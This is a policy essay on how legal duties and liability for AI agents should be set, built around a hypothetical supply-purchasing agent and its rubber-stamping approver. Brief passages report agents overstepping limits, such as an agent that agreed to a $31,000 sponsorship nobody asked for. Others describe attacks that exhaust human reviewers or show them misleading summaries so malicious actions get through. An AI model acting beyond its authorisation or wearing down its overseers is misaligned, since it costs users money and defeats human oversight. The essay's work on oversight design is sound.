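The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative's work includes agent security and ways to establish an agent's identity and permissions. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, although a law or contract can require them.

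A good identity standard could help with disputes even if it doesn't sort agents into levels. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment, a reliable record could show which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, but not whether the person who granted that permission had read the request.

### Defining an AI agent in law

Neither the AI Act nor the omnibus defines an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes broad agreement that an agent can process input from its environment and take actions that may affect it. This description doesn't specify how much a person supervises the agent, so supervised and unsupervised coding agents would both qualify.

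US law has an older definition that does depend on supervision. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual" at the time. The law lets such agents form contracts, provided their actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

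That definition would fit the programmer's agent on Tuesday, when it ran commands without asking, but probably not on Monday, when she read each request. On Wednesday she approved forty requests without reading them. Each click was arguably an "action by an individual", so the agent might again fall outside the definition. This matters little for an online purchase, because a contract made by a person is also valid. But if heavier safety duties depended on the same words, a developer could avoid them by adding an approval button.

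## What should duties on AI agents depend on?

A developer that can avoid a duty by adding an approval button will probably add one. Suppose a software company sells small businesses an agent that buys supplies, and says a person must approve everything it does. At one customer, the office manager approves 200 actions a day, spending three seconds on each.

About 180 of the 200 are easy to put right, such as requests for quotes and orders that the supplier will cancel for free. The other 20 are nonrefundable payments for things like mugs printed with the company's logo. The table compares five things that duties on this agent could depend on.

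| Duties depend on | Would they apply to this agent? | What could the seller change to escape? | Would that lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated level of autonomy | No, if they begin at full autonomy | Nothing more, because the approval button is enough | No |
| Permissions and reversibility | Yes, because it can make final payments | Limit it to orders that suppliers will refund | Yes, if a refund undoes the harm |
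| Supervision in practice | Yes, if a test shows that she misses bad orders | Ask her only about the 20 final payments, or make the button wait ten seconds | Probably with fewer requests, hardly with a slower button |
| The harm at stake | Not for mugs, but perhaps for medicines | Block dangerous or expensive purchases | Yes |
| A presumption of autonomy | Yes, until the seller proves that users catch bad orders | Improve the design until they do, or choose an easy test | Yes with a better design, no with an easy test |

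### A stated level of autonomy

If duties depend on a stated level, a company knows them before launch and a regulator can check them easily. That matters to a small developer without the money to meet unexpected duties. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal for autonomy certificates, agents certified at L4 or L5 could face stricter tests of how they plan over long periods. The purchasing agent would probably be at L4, where the user is an approver, provided that nobody can turn off its approval requests. It would then be subject to duties that start at L4 but not to those that start at L5.

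The one-page summary of a draft US Senate bill, *AI AGENT Act* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), describes an agent more loosely, as a system that can make decisions "with minimal human oversight". It presents the bill mainly as a way to protect competition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection and competition agency, before their agents could use certain platforms. If the summary's description became the legal definition, the seller of the purchasing agent could argue that 200 approvals a day are far more than minimal oversight.

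The seller would then have a reason to ask for more approvals, which could make the agent more dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them carefully with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the busier reviewer is approving requests without reading them and lets a malicious action through.

Criminals could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A dishonest supplier could tire the reviewer by sending the purchasing agent forty trivial questions before a fraudulent invoice.

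### Permissions and reversibility

Duties could instead depend on what the agent can do and whether anyone can reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by whether people can undo them. By default, its software asks a person before any action in classes R2 to R4 and leaves the user's existing rules in place for R0 and R1. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends more evidence and independent review before an action that is hard to repair.

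The 20 final payments would bring the purchasing agent under such a rule, however often the office manager clicks. The seller could avoid the rule by limiting the agent to orders that suppliers will refund. That makes wasted payments less likely, but if the agent has sent the company's bank details to a fake supplier, cancelling the order won't get them back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends judging whether people can reverse an action's consequences, not just whether they can reverse the command.

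The seller might also remove the agent's permission to pay, so that it fills a basket and the office manager completes the purchase. If she does that with one click, her job hasn't changed. A spending limit is better, as long as it applies to total spending. With a limit of $100 per payment, an agent could still spend $4,500 in a day by making 50 payments of $90.

An agent can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Yao (2026) recounts in *Acting with AI* how a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. An agent needs only permission to send messages to make a promise like that, so a rule that covered only payments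 would not apply.

Duties based on permissions would still spare many harmless agents from heavy regulation. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats an agent with read-only access to outside sources as fairly safe even when nobody is watching it. An agent that only compared prices, for example, could run unsupervised without heavy duties.

### Supervision in practice

Three seconds might be long enough for the office manager to check an order if she reorders the same printer paper at the same price every week. To find out whether she is really supervising, someone has to measure which errors she catches.

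*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several ways to do this. A company could track whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. It could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers notice. The paper proposes these as tools for developers and employers, but a regulator could turn them into a legal test.

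Suppose the seller plants one bad order a day for 20 working days and the office manager catches three. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, but even 38% is poor supervision. That would be a good reason to treat the agent as unsupervised at her company, though perhaps not at another customer's, where someone handles ten orders a day.

The seller could respond by making the approval button wait ten seconds. Her daily total would rise from ten minutes to 33, even if she spent the wait looking at her phone. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

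It would be better to ask her only about the 20 final payments, which would give her 30 seconds for each in the same ten minutes. The other 180 actions would go ahead without approval, and she could review a list of them that evening. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that genuine monitoring can provide better oversight than perfunctory approval of every decision. Yet a scale that counts approvals would rate this design as more autonomous.

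The seller should also be careful about letting the agent use her past approvals to decide when it can stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. An agent that treated her approvals as a sign of trust might stop asking about the orders she most needed to read.

A seller can fairly object that it doesn't control its customers' habits. The office manager's employer decided how many orders she handles and how much time she has. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that organisations using AI control some causes of automation bias, such as workload, and should also have duties. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design for oversight without clearly requiring their customers to carry out that oversight. A rule based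 on practice would have to divide responsibility, perhaps by holding the seller accountable for a confusing screen and the employer for an excessive workload.

### The harm at stake

Legislators could base duties on what people use an agent for instead of measuring how much they supervise it. The AI Act does this, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Buying mugs isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing agent isn't high-risk at this company. It might become high-risk at a customer that used it to choose freelancers, because recruitment is on the list.

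A legislator could also set the threshold by the size of the possible harm. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Losses like these don't justify a permit system. But an agent that buys medicines for a hospital could hurt people with a single wrong order, so heavier duties would make sense there even if a pharmacist approved every order.

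The seller could avoid the duties by preventing the agent from buying medicines or dangerous chemicals and from placing very large orders, which would make serious harm less likely. Writing "office supplies only" in the terms of service wouldn't exempt the seller if it knew hospitals were still using the agent.

A rule based only on harm gives the seller no reason to add a useless approval step, but it also doesn't reward a useful one. The hospital's agent would have the same duties whether the pharmacist caught 95% of the mistakes or 5%.

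### A presumption of autonomy

A law could presume that any agent able to take consequential actions is acting alone unless the company proves otherwise. Colorado's new hiring rules make a similar presumption about whether a score influenced a decision.

The nearest proposal for AI in general is the lawyer Htin's, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin would presume that a developer was negligent if its AI caused a harm that nobody could explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing it had followed a recognised risk-management process. Following such a process would be weak evidence of supervision, because a company can complete every risk document and still sell an agent whose users don't notice bad orders.

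A presumption of autonomy would work better if the seller had to show how many planted errors ordinary users catch after handling a normal day's requests. The purchasing agent would probably fail this test if its users did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let through most of the dangerous commands. The seller could then reduce the number of requests, show each price beside the usual one, and test again.

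A company might also look for an easier test. Anthropic's testers became less careful as a session went on, so a trial with only ten requests would make the design look better than it is. The regulator would have to set the test conditions or run the test itself.

Under the Senate draft, certification by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider had complied, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This would give companies more certainty, but anyone challenging the certificate would need evidence held mostly by the company.

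### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

A company can meet all its duties and still sell an agent that orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten, and someone then has to pay for them.

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) applies the logic of Britain's law on self-driving cars to AI agents. Under that law, the user of a self-driving car isn't criminally responsible for how it drives. An insurer compensates the victim of a crash promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent it. Interface proposes five levels of agent autonomy, with liability moving from the user to the developers as the user loses control. The brief's summary begins this shift at Level 3, but its main text leaves users "in charge" up to Level 3 and begins the shift at Level 4.

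That difference could decide who pays for the chairs. Interface gives user approval of financial transactions as an example of a control that a Level 3 or 4 agent might have. If the purchasing agent is at Level 3, the employer might pay because its office manager was in charge, even though she spent three seconds on the order. If it is at Level 4, the seller would pay more of the cost.

Interface also considers strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. This might apply to a Level 4 agent unless checks such as transaction approvals reduce the risk enough. The seller would cite its approval button as such a check, and a court would need evidence of what the button prevents.

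The British comparison is weaker than Interface's brief suggests. The Automated Vehicles Act has a single test, not the scale of autonomy levels that Interface describes, and the user's immunity depends on the government having authorised the car. Interface acknowledges that no such authorisation exists for agents. If developers graded their own agents, they could choose a low autonomy level and leave their customers liable.

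The user shouldn't escape all liability either. Interface warns of moral hazard, since people might use very autonomous agents carelessly if they knew someone else would pay. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that under ordinary agency law, people can be liable for how they select, train and oversee an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

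Proposals for supervised cars offer a way to divide the cost. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, would set clear conditions for blaming the human driver, so that manufacturers can't avoid every claim by doing so. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, summarises two of the rules, which are that the car needs effective driver monitoring and that the driver must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should. By the same reasoning, the employer should pay more if the screen plainly showed 1,000 chairs, and the seller should pay more if the screen hid the quantity behind a link or the software did not respond to months of three-second approvals.

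Yao would have courts rely mainly on the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. This works well for the Davos agent, because the man had asked for meetings, not a sponsorship. The approach is harder to apply when the log records a person's approval of every step. To be useful then, the log would also have to record what the screen displayed and how long the person looked at it.

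EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive into national law. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates individuals, so the office manager's employer probably couldn't use it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027, only contracts might settle whether a human fallback is real. A small business that accepts the seller's standard terms may have already agreed to pay for losses.

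### Which duties need a line

Some duties can apply to every agent, so nobody has to decide how autonomous each one is. The US crash-reporting order already covers serious crashes involving either assistive or autonomous cars. A similar rule for agents could require a report whenever one makes an unauthorised payment above $10,000, whether or not someone clicked "approve". Htin also proposes that organisations using AI report near misses. Developers would have to report how many payments their agents make so that the regulator could calculate a failure rate.

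The duty to report shouldn't depend on proving what caused the loss. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents where someone can establish a causal link to the system. That link is difficult to establish when a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings all contributed. If reporting required that proof, the seller of the purchasing agent could avoid reporting by blaming the office manager's click.

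Describing a product honestly doesn't require a threshold either. The seller can truthfully advertise that a person approves every order, but it shouldn't say that a person checks every order if its own records show that the person spends three seconds on each.

Outsiders also need a way to correct mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends letting people challenge an agent's actions even if they never used it and have no access to its console. For example, a supplier whose order the agent wrongly cancelled needs someone to contact, regardless of who approved the cancellation.

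Prior approval by a regulator needs a threshold, because no regulator could examine every office assistant before sale. Permissions and possible harm are the best candidates, since an inspector can assess both before the agent has any users. Evidence that users supervise the agent could then count in the seller's favour. A seller that proved users catch bad orders might receive approval with fewer conditions, much as Utah's acne software gets less oversight as its results come in.

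Shifting liability from the user to the developer requires an autonomy threshold if the user gets immunity or the developer becomes strictly liable, because both need to know which rule applies when they buy insurance. Ordinary negligence doesn't require a threshold, since a jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault.

### Cost, privacy and safer designs

Tests of supervision would be a heavy burden for small developers. A trial that pays 100 people $200 each for a day costs $20,000 before analysis. Repeating it after monthly updates would cost $240,000 a year, which could put a three-person start-up out of business. Feng and colleagues' evaluation could also take five rounds of tasks to establish one agent's autonomy level.

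Exempting small companies would solve this, but their agents can empty a bank account as quickly as anyone else's. It would be safer to exempt a small developer from the tests if it caps what its agent can spend. Strict liability is harder to avoid this way, and Htin worries it could stifle open-source development. Interface accepts that stricter liability might deter smaller companies but says conclusive evidence is limited.

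Measuring supervision also threatens privacy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. The office manager might lose a bonus for approving too quickly or too slowly. A developer could test paid volunteers instead and publish only the overall results, but volunteers may be more careful than usual, and overall results would not reveal the customer where nobody reads anything. Duties based on permissions or harm need no data about individual reviewers, which is a strong reason to start with those duties.

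If a seller's duties depended on how its agent was used in practice, the seller couldn't know them before launch, and the agent might change category during a busy December. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to real tests of whether oversight works. Checklists are more predictable, but nobody could list everything that affects a reviewer's attention. Rules based on an agent's purpose are uncertain too. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses under the EU's risk categories. A test would give the seller much of the certainty it needs if its conditions were published and its result stayed valid for a year unless the agent changed substantially.

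Developers may also stop building supervised agents if supervision doesn't reduce their legal duties. Interface argues that a higher standard of care for Level 5 agents would encourage developers to offer controls such as payment approvals, and that equal treatment would remove much of that incentive. Suppose approvals stop half of all bad orders but annoy customers. A seller with the same duties either way would be tempted to remove the approvals, and twice as many bad orders would go through. Customers might not object, since Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

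This is a good argument for lighter duties when approvals work. But if the office manager stops only one bad order in twenty, lighter duties reward the seller for a step that does almost nothing. They also discourage the seller from sending her 20 requests that she has time to read instead of 200.
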